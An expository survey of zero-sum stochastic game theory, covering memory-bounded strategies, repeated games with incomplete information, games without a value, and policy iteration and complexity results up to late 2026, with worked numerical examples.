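After n stages, Blackwell and Ferguson's counter and the credit in Mertens and Neyman's strategy can each take about n different values. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* shows that a number of memory states proportional to log n is enough for the first n stages of every finite stochastic game. With high probability, the paper's strategy never exceeds this limit.

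Updating the memory at random reduces the number of states needed. The player occasionally multiplies or divides the credit by a number slightly above 1, instead of adding each small change, with probabilities chosen so that the average change is right. For ε = 0.1, the paper's bound is about 5,000 memory states over a million stages. If the updates follow a fixed deterministic rule that ignores the date, the number of states needed in the Big Match grows in proportion to n.

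These strategies work even if the opponent can read the player's memory. But with a fixed finite number of public memory states, player 1 cannot guarantee a positive payoff in the Big Match, even with a clock. Player 2 starts with the strategy of always playing R. If player 1 still earns a substantial amount at late stages, the game must often remain open in memory states where player 1 hardly ever plays T. Player 2 can then switch to L at those stages and in those memory states. Repeating this step produces a list of strategies, and player 2 can bring player 1's long-run payoff as close to 0 as desired by choosing at random among enough of them.

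If the memory is private, however, a player with a clock and finitely many memory states can come within ε of the value in every game with a single non-absorbing state.

The need for memory also depends on what player 1 knows about the opponent. If player 2 is sure to play L with the same probability y at every stage, player 1 can play T with probability 1/2 at the first stage and B at every later stage. This earns y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 in the long run. The same strategy is useless against an opponent who can change, because player 2 can play R once and L from then on. *Playing against a stationary opponent (2025)* adds an action for player 2 to the Big Match and finds that strategies based only on the date then fall short even against stationary opponents, but an automaton with two memory states is enough.

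It is still an open question whether finitely many private memory states are enough in every finite stochastic game.

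## From 1966: players who do not see the same things

In Shapley's model, both players see the state and every past action, so they know the same things at the start of each stage. In 1966, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler dropped this assumption in a report on gradual disarmament. In a conflict, for example, one side may know what weapons it has while the other must infer this from the first side's behaviour. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) names the 1966 report as one of several in which the subject originated.

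Short games and discounted games usually still have a value when players have less information, but their optimal strategies then depend on more than the current state. Very long games may no longer have a value.

### Two tables and one informed player

Chance picks table a or table b with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. The players then use that table at every stage.

| | L | R |
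|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 in table a, 0 in table b | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 in table a, 1 in table b |

After each stage, both players see the row and the column, but player 2 does not see the payment. Otherwise, player 2 could identify the table from the first payment of 1.

If they play once, player 1 should choose T in table a and B in table b. This earns 1 in one of the two tables whichever column player 2 chooses, so 1/2 on average. If player 2 chooses L or R with equal probability, no row earns more than 1/2 on average in either table, so the value is 1/2.

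If they play many times, the same plan tells player 2 the table after one stage. From then on, player 2 plays R in table a or L in table b and pays nothing. Player 1 does better by tossing a coin between T and B without regard to the table, which earns 1/4 per stage for ever. Over n stages, player 1 can toss the coin until the last stage and only then use the information, for an average of

1/4 + 1/(4n).

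This is 1/2, 3/8 and 1/3 for one, two and three stages, which are the exact values of those games. The long-run value is 1/4.

Changing who knows what changes these numbers:

| Who knows the table | Played once | Repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither player | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only player 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only player 1, whose rows player 2 cannot see | 1/2 | 1/2 |

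In the long run, player 1 does no better by knowing the table than if neither player knew it, unless player 1's actions are also hidden.

### How much to reveal

Renault (2018) gives the general rule in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Let p be the probability that player 2 assigns to table a, and let u(p) be the value of the game in which player 1 ignores the information. The players are then in effect using the average of the two tables, weighted by p and 1 − p. In the example, this average has p and 1 − p on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so u(p) = p(1 − p).

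Player 1 can also reveal some information about the table by making the first row depend on it. This can move player 2's belief from p to any set of new beliefs whose average is p. If player 1 then ignores its private information, it earns the average of u over the new beliefs. The highest such average is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the uniform value.

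In the first example, p(1 − p) is already concave, so player 1 gains nothing by revealing the table. In another of Renault's examples, player 1 should reveal part of what he knows. Each cell gives the payoff in table a and then in table b.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| **B** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |

If player 1 ignores the table, player 2 plays R and pays 0 on average. If player 1 reveals it, player 2 plays M in table a or L in table b and again pays 0. Player 1 can do better by choosing T with probability 3/4 in table a and 1/4 in table b, then repeating the chosen row forever. After seeing T, player 2 assigns probability 3/4 to table a. Row T then gives player 1 an average of 3, 1 and 1 in the three columns, and the calculation for B is symmetrical. Player 1 therefore gets at least 1 per stage on average by revealing the table only partly.

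Player 1 cannot beat cav u in the long run because the movement of player 2's belief is limited. The expected belief after the next stage equals the current belief, so the expected squares of all its movements add up to at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts. Player 1 can use the information only by choosing rows differently in the two tables, which moves the belief. Player 1 must therefore play almost as if uninformed in most stages of a long game. Renault's upper bound on the n-stage value in the first example is 1/4 + 1/√n, which is 0.26 for 10,000 stages.

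### A guarantee without a belief

Player 2 would have to know player 1's strategy to update a belief about the table. Seeing T is evidence for table a only if player 1 plays T more often in that table. In an equilibrium, we can assume that player 2's belief is correct, but we cannot assume this when finding a minimax strategy.

Kohlberg found in 1975 a strategy for player 2 that needs no belief at all. It uses a theorem of Blackwell's about steering an average of several payoffs at once towards a target. In the first example, player 2 keeps two running averages, one of what player 1 would have earned so far in table a and one for table b, and tries to keep both at or below 1/4. Let eₐ and e_b be the amounts by which they exceed 1/4, or 0 where they do not. If at least one is positive, player 2 plays L with probability

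e_b/(eₐ + e_b).

If only the average for table a is too high, player 2 plays R, where the payoff is 0 in that table. If both averages are too high by the same amount, player 2 tosses a coin. After n stages, the expected overshoot is at most 2/√n against any strategy of player 1. To follow this strategy, player 2 needs to know only the actions, which are public.

### Hidden actions and changing tables

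Aumann and Maschler's theorem also covers games in which player 2 sees only signals about player 1's actions. A strategy of player 1 then reveals nothing if the signals have the same probabilities in both tables, even if the actions behind them differ. The function u becomes the value of the game in which player 1 uses only strategies that reveal nothing, and the long-run value is again cav u. If player 2 gets no signals at all, no strategy reveals anything, which explains the 1/2 in the last row of the table above. With visible actions, the difference between the n-stage value and the long-run value is at most of order 1/n^(1/2), but with signals it can be of order 1/n^(1/3).

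Player 1 also gives up less by using a secret that soon goes out of date. Suppose that after each stage the table stays the same with probability α and otherwise switches to the other one, and that only player 1 sees this happen. At α = 1/2, the table is drawn afresh at every stage, so player 1 can use the information every time and the value is 1/2. For α between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is α/(4α − 1), which falls to 2/5 as α rises. The formula does not hold all the way to α = 1, where the value is 1/4, and in 2018 Renault was still asking for the value at α = 0.9.

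Player 1 can do all the revealing at the first stage if the payoff table is fixed, but if the table changes, player 2's belief drifts and player 1 may have to reveal information repeatedly. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) finds ranges of beliefs in which staying silent gives player 1 a poor payoff. When the belief enters such a range, player 1 reveals just enough to move it to one end or the other.

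### When neither player sees the state

Suppose the state is hidden from both players, but they see each other's actions and receive the same signals. Both can then use Bayes' rule to compute the same belief about the state without knowing each other's strategies, because neither has private information that their actions could reveal. This belief can serve as a state that both players see. With discounting, Shapley's equation holds with beliefs in place of states, and each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current belief. Saha (2014), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Partial Information and Average Payoff*, shows that a value and optimal strategies also exist for long-run averages under certain conditions, mainly that the hidden state keeps returning to a bounded region however the players act.

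Without such conditions, the discounted values may not converge as the players become more patient. They always converge in ordinary finite stochastic games, and Mertens conjectured in 1986 that the same holds for all finite games with signals. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved this with a game that has only seven states, in which the players take turns and even observe the payoffs.

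One player is in charge at a time. Player 1 receives 0 per stage while in charge and 1 per stage while player 2 is in charge, so each wants to hand control to the other. The player in charge can wait or quit. Quitting normally hands over control, but it may freeze the payoff for ever at its current level, which is bad for the player who quits.

Waiting reduces this risk. At each stage, a favourable signal arrives with probability 1/2, and an unfavourable one resets the count of favourable signals to zero. For player 1, n favourable signals in a row reduce the risk to 2⁻ⁿ, but collecting them takes about 2ⁿ stages. For player 2, the risk falls only at every second signal. Player 1 can therefore choose among the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, but player 2 only among 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, ….

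The best compromise between danger and delay is a risk of about √(2(1 − γ)). When this number is on both players' lists, they are equally well placed and the value is close to 1/2. When it is only on player 1's list, player 2 has to accept half or double the ideal risk, which raises the combined cost of danger and delay by a quarter. For patient players, the value is roughly player 2's cost divided by the sum of both costs, or 1.25/(1 + 1.25) = 5/9 in this case. Ziliotto's formula gives these values when player 2 starts in charge:

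| 1 − γ | 1/512 | 1/2048 | 1/8192 | 1/32768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal risk, about** | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| **Value** | 0.531 | 0.568 | 0.508 | 0.559 |

The discounted values oscillate, approaching 1/2 along one sequence of discount factors and 5/9 along another. Each discounted game has a value and pure optimal strategies, but these values have no limit as the players become more patient, so there is no uniform value. Ziliotto also built games in which the n-stage values fail to converge. Bewley and Kohlberg's proof of convergence does not apply here because it needs finitely many polynomial inequalities, and the players can reach infinitely many beliefs.

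### Beliefs about beliefs

In Aumann and Maschler's games, player 1 knows everything that player 2 knows and can therefore work out what player 2 should believe. Suppose instead that player 2 receives a private tip about the table. Player 1 still knows the table, but no longer knows what player 2 believes about it, and so cannot tell how much playing a given row will reveal. Player 2 has to consider what player 1 thinks the tip was, player 1 has to consider what player 2 thinks about that, and so on. Harsanyi called this the "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" (quoted in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, 2008).

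Nested beliefs block Shapley's recursion, which needs a summary of the past that both players share and that determines the value of the rest of the game. When both players have private information, their beliefs about the state are not enough to determine that value. *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games* (2013) compares two starting situations. In both, player 2 gives one of two states a probability of 3/4 or 1/4, equally often, and player 1 gives it 0, 1/2 or 1, each a third of the time. The two games still have different values, because the players' beliefs are paired differently.

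The recursion works again if the state includes the entire hierarchy of beliefs. A belief about the original state is a list of probabilities, a belief about the other player's belief is a probability distribution over all such lists, and each further level is a distribution over the level below. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) describes the resulting equivalent game, in which both players see everything and the discounted and n-stage values are unchanged. Its set of states is the universal belief space, which *Data as Commodity* (2025) calls "useless for computation".

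The hierarchy of beliefs stops early when one player knows everything the other knows. *Recursive games* (2015) shows that if that player does not see the state, the value depends only on what the other player believes about the better-informed player's belief. If that player does see the state, the other player's belief about the state is enough. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the computational advantage of one-sided games, where practical algorithms have made the most progress.

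A player who knows the state may still not know everything the opponent knows. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, study games in which the players do not share the starting probabilities. If the players disagreed about these, they would calculate different expected payoffs, and the game would no longer be zero-sum in expectation. Sorin and Zamir therefore have the probabilities themselves drawn at random and shown only to player 2. The table is then drawn and shown only to player 1.

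The repeated game need not have a value, even though player 1 knows the true table. In Sorin and Zamir's example, player 1 would gain if player 2's belief lay in a certain middle range. But player 2 has seen the starting probabilities, so whenever player 1's behaviour would bring an outsider's belief into that range, player 2's belief lies outside it. Player 2 then has a column where the payoff is 0. Player 1 can guarantee only 0, but player 2 cannot hold the payoff down to 0.

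### When the value survives

Nested beliefs make a value hard to compute, but a finite game with a fixed last stage still has one. Each player has finitely many pure strategies, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Renault notes that a more general minimax theorem guarantees a value in discounted games. Both results hold however the private information is divided between the players.

Players who randomise one move at a time must remember what they have seen and done, though. In the first section's example of going left twice or right twice, suppose that player 2 secretly guesses a direction and player 1 wins 1 by going twice in the other direction. If player 1 has a memory, player 1 can win half the time, which is the value. A player 1 without memory can guarantee at most 1/4, by tossing a coin for each move. The lowest limit that player 2 can enforce is still 1/2, because player 1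 could always go in the direction that player 2 guesses at most half the time. These two amounts differ, so the game has no value in behaviour strategies.

Memory is not enough in endless games with private information on both sides. In an example Renault takes from Mertens and Zamir, player 1 knows whether one coin landed a or a′, and player 2 knows whether another landed b or b′. Player 2 chooses among four columns.

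| Coins | Payoffs for Top | Payoffs for Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **a, b** | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| **a, b′** | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **a′, b** | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **a′, b′** | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Let p be player 2's probability for a and q player 1's probability for b. Averaging the tables shows that, if both players ignore what they know, the value is

−min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

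At the start p = q = 1/2, and this is 0. But if player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 can reveal the second coin, which moves q to 0 or 1 and the value to −1/2. If player 1 reveals the first coin completely, player 2 can keep quiet, and the value is again −1/2. Player 1 does best by revealing enough to move p to 1/4 or 3/4. Player 2 can then lower the value to −1/4, by revealing or keeping quiet, but no further.

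Wherever player 2 moves q, player 1 can respond by moving p to either q or 1 − q, since 1/2 always lies between them, and the value is then 0. So in the long run player 1 can guarantee −1/4 and player 2 can enforce only 0, because each does better by waiting for the other to finish revealing information.

Mertens and Zamir nevertheless proved that the n-stage values and the discounted values of such games converge to the same limit. But these games lack a pair of strategies that works for all long games at once. Renault reports Neyman's result that, if the players have different information about when the game will end, any number between the two guarantees can be the value of a long game.

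Two other changes to the model can remove the value. The first is to score an endless game differently. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) considers payoffs that depend only on the distant future and finds that player 1 can still guarantee the concave function from Aumann and Maschler's theorem, but player 2 may be unable to enforce it. The second is to allow uncountably many states, such as positions on a road. Yan and colleagues point out that a partially observable game may then have no value even with discounting, and they restrict their method to games that have one.

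### Upper and lower values

Both guarantees still hold when they differ. The lower value is the most that player 1 can secure, and the upper value is the lowest limit player 2 can enforce, to within any ε. In the left-right game, player 1 can secure 1/4 and player 2 can keep the payoff at or below 1/2. The theory does not determine where between these values the payoff will fall. The game has no Nash equilibrium to settle this, because an equilibrium would make the two values equal.

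The gap also measures how much it is worth to know the opponent's strategy. If player 1 learns player 2's strategy before choosing, player 1 can get at least the upper value. If player 2 learns player 1's strategy first, player 2 can keep the payoff from exceeding the lower value. A written note of the first move would help the forgetful player 1 as much as learning player 2's strategy, since it would raise the payoff player 1 can guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2.

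Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, show how to bound the upper and lower values with a recursion. They imagine that each player has a coordinator who sees only what both players know. The right action may depend on the player's private information, so the coordinator gives the player a rule for choosing one. In the two-table game, player 1's rule might be "T if the table is a, B if it is b".

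The coordinators still can't form a shared belief unless each knows the other's rules. Kartik and Nayyar therefore define an expanded game in which both coordinators see all past rules. Now they share a belief about the state and about both players' private information, and one can work backwards from the last stage. At each belief, one recursion takes the maximum over player 1's rules of the minimum over player 2's, and the other takes them in the opposite order. The results satisfy

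lower value ≤ max-min result ≤ min-max result ≤ upper value.

The two results in the middle are bounds on what the players can guarantee. No strategy in the real game guarantees player 1 more than the max-min result, and no strategy lets player 2 hold the payoff below the min-max result. The actual guarantees may be worse for both players. In the left-right game, the two recursions give 1/4 and 1/2, which equal the actual guarantees. If the real game has a value, all four numbers are equal, and either recursion computes that value.

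The recursions do not automatically provide strategies, because the coordinators use information about each other's rules that the real players lack. Kartik and Nayyar show that a player who sees everything can still use a strategy from the recursion in the real game and guarantee the value.

### Values that no algorithm can find

Even when a long-run value exists, it may be impossible to compute. For ordinary finite stochastic games, Attia and Oliu-Barton's formula can be used to approximate it. When the state is hidden, the problem is undecidable even for a single player, meaning no algorithm can approximate the value correctly in every case. Two-player games include these one-player problems, so they are at least as hard.

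*Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) presents a proof that a single player facing a hidden state can always get within ε of the best long-run average with finitely many memory states. The difficulty is that no algorithm can calculate from the rules how many are needed. If one could, we could approximate the value by searching all strategies of that size.

Discounting avoids this problem because late stages carry so little weight that a finite game is a good approximation. That game may still be far too large to solve in practice.

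Some long-run problems with hidden states are also decidable. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) studies one-player problems in which the state becomes known from time to time. Approximating their long-run value is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm exists but needs exponential time in the worst case. For two players, *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) considers games in which random transitions keep mixing the states, so the starting state gradually stops mattering.

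## From 1966: policy iteration and how hard these games are to solve

When both players see the state, value iteration solves every discounted game, but it can be slow. By the contraction argument, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. In 1966 Hoffman and Karp published a form of policy iteration, which improves a strategy, computes exactly what it guarantees, and then improves it again. This often takes far fewer rounds than value iteration. How many rounds any method needs in the worst case, and whether some method is always fast, became famous open questions. Researchers largely settled them for turn-based games in late 2026.

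### Fixing one player's strategy

Hoffman and Karp's method, told from player 1's side, goes as follows.

1. Choose any stationary strategy x for player 1.
2. With x fixed, player 2 faces a Markov decision process. Solve it exactly. The result, g(s), is what x guarantees from state s.
3. Build the stage game of each state from g, and let player 1's minimax mixtures in these games be the new strategy.
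4. Stop if every stage game is worth g(s). Otherwise go back to step 2.

Take a game with one live state and γ = 3/4:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 12, and play again | 24, and play again with probability 1/3 |
| **B** | 8, and play again | 4, and play again |

If play stops after (T, R), all later payoffs are 0. With an estimate f for the live state, the stage game is

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
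| **T** | 3 + ¾f | 6 + ¼f |
| **B** | 2 + ¾f | 1 + ¾f |

Suppose player 1 starts with B. Player 1 then gets 8 if player 2 always plays L and 4 if player 2 always plays R, so B guarantees 4. At f = 4 the rows of the stage game are (6, 7) and (5, 4), and player 1's minimax strategy is T. Player 2's best reply to T is R, which gives player 1 8. At f = 8 the rows are (9, 8) and (8, 7), the stage game is worth 8, and the method stops with the exact value. Value iteration from 0 gives 3, 5.25, 6.94 and 7.73 in its first four steps and never quite reaches 8.

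The guarantee cannot fall from one round to the next. Let Φₓ again be the rule that gives each state the worst payoff x can produce in its stage game, and let x′ be the new strategy. Then

g = Φₓg ≤ Φg = Φₓ′g.

Applying Φₓ′ repeatedly can only raise these numbers, and they converge to what x′ guarantees. The new guarantee is therefore at least Φg, so a round of policy iteration is at least as good as a round of value iteration from the same point.

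In a turn-based game, each player has finitely many pure stationary strategies, and the guarantee improves until it is optimal, so policy iteration must stop at the exact value. In a concurrent game, it may never stop. In Renault's example with γ = 3/4, if player 1 starts by playing T with probability 1/2, the guarantees equal the estimates from value iteration. Player 2's best reply is always R, which ends the game at once, so looking further ahead does not improve the guarantees.

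In *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, Bertsekas (2021) identifies step 2 as the method's main weakness, because solving a whole decision process in every round can take a lot of computation. Van der Wal's variant saves time by running only a few rounds of value iteration in that step.

### Updating both players at once

In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a version of step 2 that requires less computation. Their method keeps a strategy for each player and computes the payoffs if both players stuck to these strategies, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. Both players then switch to their minimax mixtures in the resulting stage games.

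On Renault's example with γ = 3/4, where the value is 2/3, this works extremely well.

| Round | Value iteration, and Hoffman and Karp | Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.6154 |
| 2 | 0.6154 | 0.6661 |
| 3 | 0.6500 | 0.6667 |

After the third round, the method that needs less computation has an error of about one ten-millionth. Bertsekas cites computational studies in which this method, when it converged, did so much faster than competing methods.

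It can also fail to converge. Bertsekas mentions a counterexample by van der Wal with a single live state, and the game above, which has that form, shows what goes wrong. Start from an estimate of 0:

- At f = 0 the rows are (3, 6) and (2, 1), and the minimax pair is (T, L). If the players repeated it for ever, player 1 would get 12.
- At f = 12 the rows are (12, 9) and (11, 10), and the minimax pair is (B, R). Repeated for ever, it gives 4.
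- At f = 4 the minimax pair is (T, L) again, which gives 12.

The estimates jump between 12 and 4 and never approach 8. The error comes from evaluating a pair of strategies as if the opponent would never react. Against T, player 2 does better by switching to R, so T guarantees only 8. Player 1 would get 12 only if player 2 never switched. Hoffman and Karp avoid this error by letting player 2 respond before they assign a value to player 1's strategy.

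Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak had themselves noticed that their method is a form of Newton's method for solving f = Φf. Newton's method replaces a curve by the straight line that touches it at the current estimate, solves the problem for the line, and repeats. In the cycling game,

- Φf = 3 + ¾f for f up to 6
- Φf = 6 + ¼f for f from 6 to 10
- Φf = 1 + ¾f for f above 10.

The graph becomes flatter at 6 and steeper again at 10, and the solution, 8, is on the flat piece between them. From 4, Newton's method follows the first piece, whose line has its solution at 12. From 12, it follows the last piece, whose line has its solution at 4, so the method returns to where it started. If player 1 were alone, Φ would be a maximum of straight lines, so its graph could only become steeper. Each line would then lie on or below the graph, and after the first step the estimates would climb to the value without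 overshooting. If player 2 were alone, the graph could only become flatter, and by the same argument the estimates would descend to the value. A game combines maxima and minima, so its graph can become steeper in some places and flatter in others.

Bertsekas's repair separates the two players' choices. Player 1 first chooses a mixture, and player 2 then chooses a column knowing the mixture but not the row it will produce. This leaves the value unchanged, since a minimax mixture guarantees player 1 the value even when player 2 knows the mixture. Each player now has a separate kind of position, and Bertsekas splits the discount between the two. With γ = 0.81, for example, each half-stage can have a discount factor of 0.9.

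Each player keeps two estimates for a position, one from the latest improvement and one from the latest evaluation. When evaluating a strategy, a player uses the more pessimistic of the opponent's two estimates, so an opponent's mistake can no longer inflate the result. The other player still does not optimise during evaluation. Bertsekas proves convergence using a contraction that holds with the same factor whichever strategies the players currently have. The proof does not require each new pair of strategies to improve on the last. Several processors can therefore each update their own part of the state space without waiting for one another.

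### Continuous states and a known starting state

If the state includes a position on a road, there are infinitely many stage games. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan et al., 2022) treats discounted games of this kind in which each player perceives a continuous environment through a neural network that sorts it into finitely many percepts. The paper assumes that the payoffs and the other parts of the model are also constant, in a suitable sense, on each of finitely many regions.

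Their value iteration stores one number per region. Applying the Shapley operator to such a function gives another of the same kind, usually with smaller regions. Each round therefore needs only finitely many matrix games, but the number of regions can grow quickly. Their other algorithm extends Bertsekas's policy iteration to continuous states. It solves no matrix games, because in every step one player optimises while the other player's numbers stay fixed. Both algorithms need a finite description of the set of environments that the network maps to each percept.

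All the methods so far solve the game from every state, but a player who knows the starting state may need only a small part of that solution. Buffet and colleagues, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2020), keep a lower estimate l and an upper estimate u of the value and refine them along simulated plays from the starting state.

Each player is optimistic during a simulation. Player 1 uses the minimax mixture x of the stage game built from u, and player 2 uses the minimax mixture y of the one built from l. Against y, the mixture x earns at least the value of the stage game built from u. Against x, the mixture y concedes at most the value of the one built from l. Subtracting the two games cancels today's payoff and leaves

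new gap at s ≤ γ · (average gap at the next state under x and y).

If the gap at the starting state is too wide, the gap at some likely successor must therefore be wide too. The search goes there, continues in the same way, and updates both estimates on the way back. A gap t stages ahead counts only γᵗ as much. With payoffs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a target gap of 0.01, nothing beyond 44 stages matters. Buffet and colleagues prove that the search reaches any accuracy in finite time. It saves the most computation when sensible play visits few states, and little when chance spreads play across all of them.

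### Turn-based games: a question from 1992

In 1992, Condon studied simple stochastic games, the simplest turn-based games with chance. Each state belongs to player 1, player 2 or chance, and player 1 wants to reach a target. The question is whether player 1 can do so with probability at least 1/2.

If the answer is yes, a pure stationary strategy for player 1 is a short proof of it. Checking the proof means fixing that strategy and solving player 2's decision process, which takes polynomial time. If the answer is no, a strategy for player 2 is a proof of the same kind. The problem is therefore in both NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly, and coNP, the class whose "no" answers do. Problems in both classes are rarely hard, and many turned out to have polynomial algorithms, but for more than thirty years nobody found one for Condon's problem.

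Linear programming does not solve these games directly. If only player 1 makes choices, the values are the smallest numbers that are at least what each action yields, and if only player 2 does, they are the largest numbers that are at most what each action yields. A two-player game needs the first condition in player 1's states and the second in player 2's, and no single objective achieves both.

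Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, settled the case of a fixed discount factor. For a game with n states and m actions in all, they proved that policy iteration takes at most on the order of

(m/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ))

rounds. The bound does not depend on how many digits the payoffs and probabilities have, which is what "strongly polynomial" adds to "polynomial". The proof uses the comparison with value iteration. After about log(n/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) rounds, the error has shrunk so much that at least one action in the earlier strategies can never return. There are only m actions to rule out.

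The bound is useful at γ = 0.9 but more than ten times larger at γ = 0.99. Each extra 9 in γ multiplies 1/(1 − γ) by ten, so when γ is part of the input, the bound is exponential in the length of the input. Friedmann and Fearnley found games and decision processes on which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds when γ is part of the input, and also under long-run averages.

### Why values do not always give strategies

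Mean-payoff games are turn-based games with long-run average payoffs and no chance moves. The players move a token along the arrows of a graph, and each arrow has a payoff. Both players have optimal strategies that are pure and stationary, and this remains true if some positions are random.

Once the values of a discounted game are known, solving the stage games gives optimal strategies. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, show that finding optimal strategies for a mean-payoff game from its values is as hard as solving the game. A game with two positions, u and w, shows that a move can preserve the value without being optimal. At u, player 1 can stay or move to w, and gets 0 either way. At w, player 2 must move back to u and chooses whether player 1 gets 0 or −2. Both positions are worth 0, because player 1 can stay at u forever.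 Moving to w therefore preserves the value, but a player 1 who always does so guarantees a mean payoff of only −1.

Knowing an optimal strategy for player 2 does not help either. Always giving 0 at w is optimal for player 2, since it holds player 1 to 0. But one of player 1's best responses is to keep moving to w, which guarantees only −1. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding one player's optimal strategy from the other's is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving a mean-payoff game from scratch.

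Their reduction turns any mean-payoff game into one in which every position has the highest value of the original. It also combines games so that the value of the combined game is the average of their unknown values. Combining a game with its mirror image therefore gives a game with value 0 at every position, so a method for finding strategies in games known to have value 0 could be used to solve all other mean-payoff games.

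An algorithm that finds the values of every mean-payoff game can be used to find optimal strategies, though. We delete one of player 1's arrows and compute the values again. If no value has fallen, we leave the arrow out, and otherwise we put it back. We repeat this with the other arrows until one remains at each of player 1's positions. These arrows form an optimal strategy, and finding them requires solving at most one smaller game per arrow. The same argument works with random positions.

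### The results of 2026

Andersson and Miltersen had proved that simple stochastic games and turn-based stochastic games with discounted, mean or parity payoffs are equivalent up to polynomial factors. In a parity game, each position carries a whole number, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps recurring is odd or even. Parity games without chance already had quasipolynomial algorithms, whose running time on an input of length n is at most n raised to a fixed power of log n.

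The best earlier algorithms for mean-payoff games either had running times that grew in proportion to the size of the payoffs or were randomised and subexponential, such as Zwick's algorithm of July 2026. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) describes another line of work that gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for both simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games. For a game with n positions, that algorithm's running time is the input size raised to a power proportional to √n.

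On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, all found by an unreleased OpenAI model. The most general algorithm applies to turn-based stochastic games with long-run average payoffs. Its running time on an input of length L is L raised to a power proportional to log L.

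That algorithm finds the states whose value is at least 0. Subtracting c from every payoff and running it again tests whether a value is at least c. The values are fractions whose numerators and denominators have a limited number of digits, so polynomially many such tests are enough to find them exactly. Deleting actions one at a time then gives strategies.

In the same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached the same class of running times with a more general method that uses only the contraction property of the Shapley operator. For each state, their algorithm keeps an interval that contains the state's value, and in each round it cuts an eighth off one end of every interval. After 35 rounds, the intervals have less than 1% of their original length, however close γ is to 1.

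The difficult step is deciding which end to cut. The algorithm splits the states into two halves, solves a smaller problem for each, and gets an answer that is reliable only when the value is extremely close to one end. It then combines many of these weak answers by a weighted vote. This method solves simple stochastic games exactly and, through known equivalences, the other turn-based games. It also approximates the values of discounted concurrent games.

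*Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026), also from October, studies an older puzzle: why policy iteration performs well in practice when its worst case is exponential. Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's running time after a little random noise is added to the payoffs. Soleymani and Farina credit two groups with polynomial bounds of this kind for deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games on every graph. Earlier bounds had needed special graphs. The games that make policy iteration slow therefore depend on exact payoffs, at least where chance plays no part, but the results do not cover an opponent who picks those payoffs.

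On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, unlike in Khachiyan's method, the number of operations doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Each round of Hoffman and Karp's method solves linear programs for the stage games and for player 2's decision process, so each round now has a strongly polynomial algorithm, although the number of rounds can still be huge.

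*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses part of OpenAI's construction to solve turn-based games with k random positions and long-run average payoffs. The algorithm finds the exact value of every position and optimal strategies for both players.

They begin with deterministic discounted games and, like Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, update both players together. But they evaluate each strategy by what it guarantees, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the value. They change an action only where the new bound is better than the old guarantee, so the method cannot cycle. The largest gap between the bounds at least halves each round.

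To handle a random position, they replace it with an end state of unknown value. The correct value is the one that satisfies the position's own equation. They run the deterministic algorithm with this unknown, resolving each comparison as it arises. Finally, they choose a discount factor γ close enough to 1 that the optimal discounted strategies are also optimal for long-run averages. Even a single random position can make this γ exponentially close to 1, so the earlier bound, which depends on 1/(1 − γ), would not have helped here.

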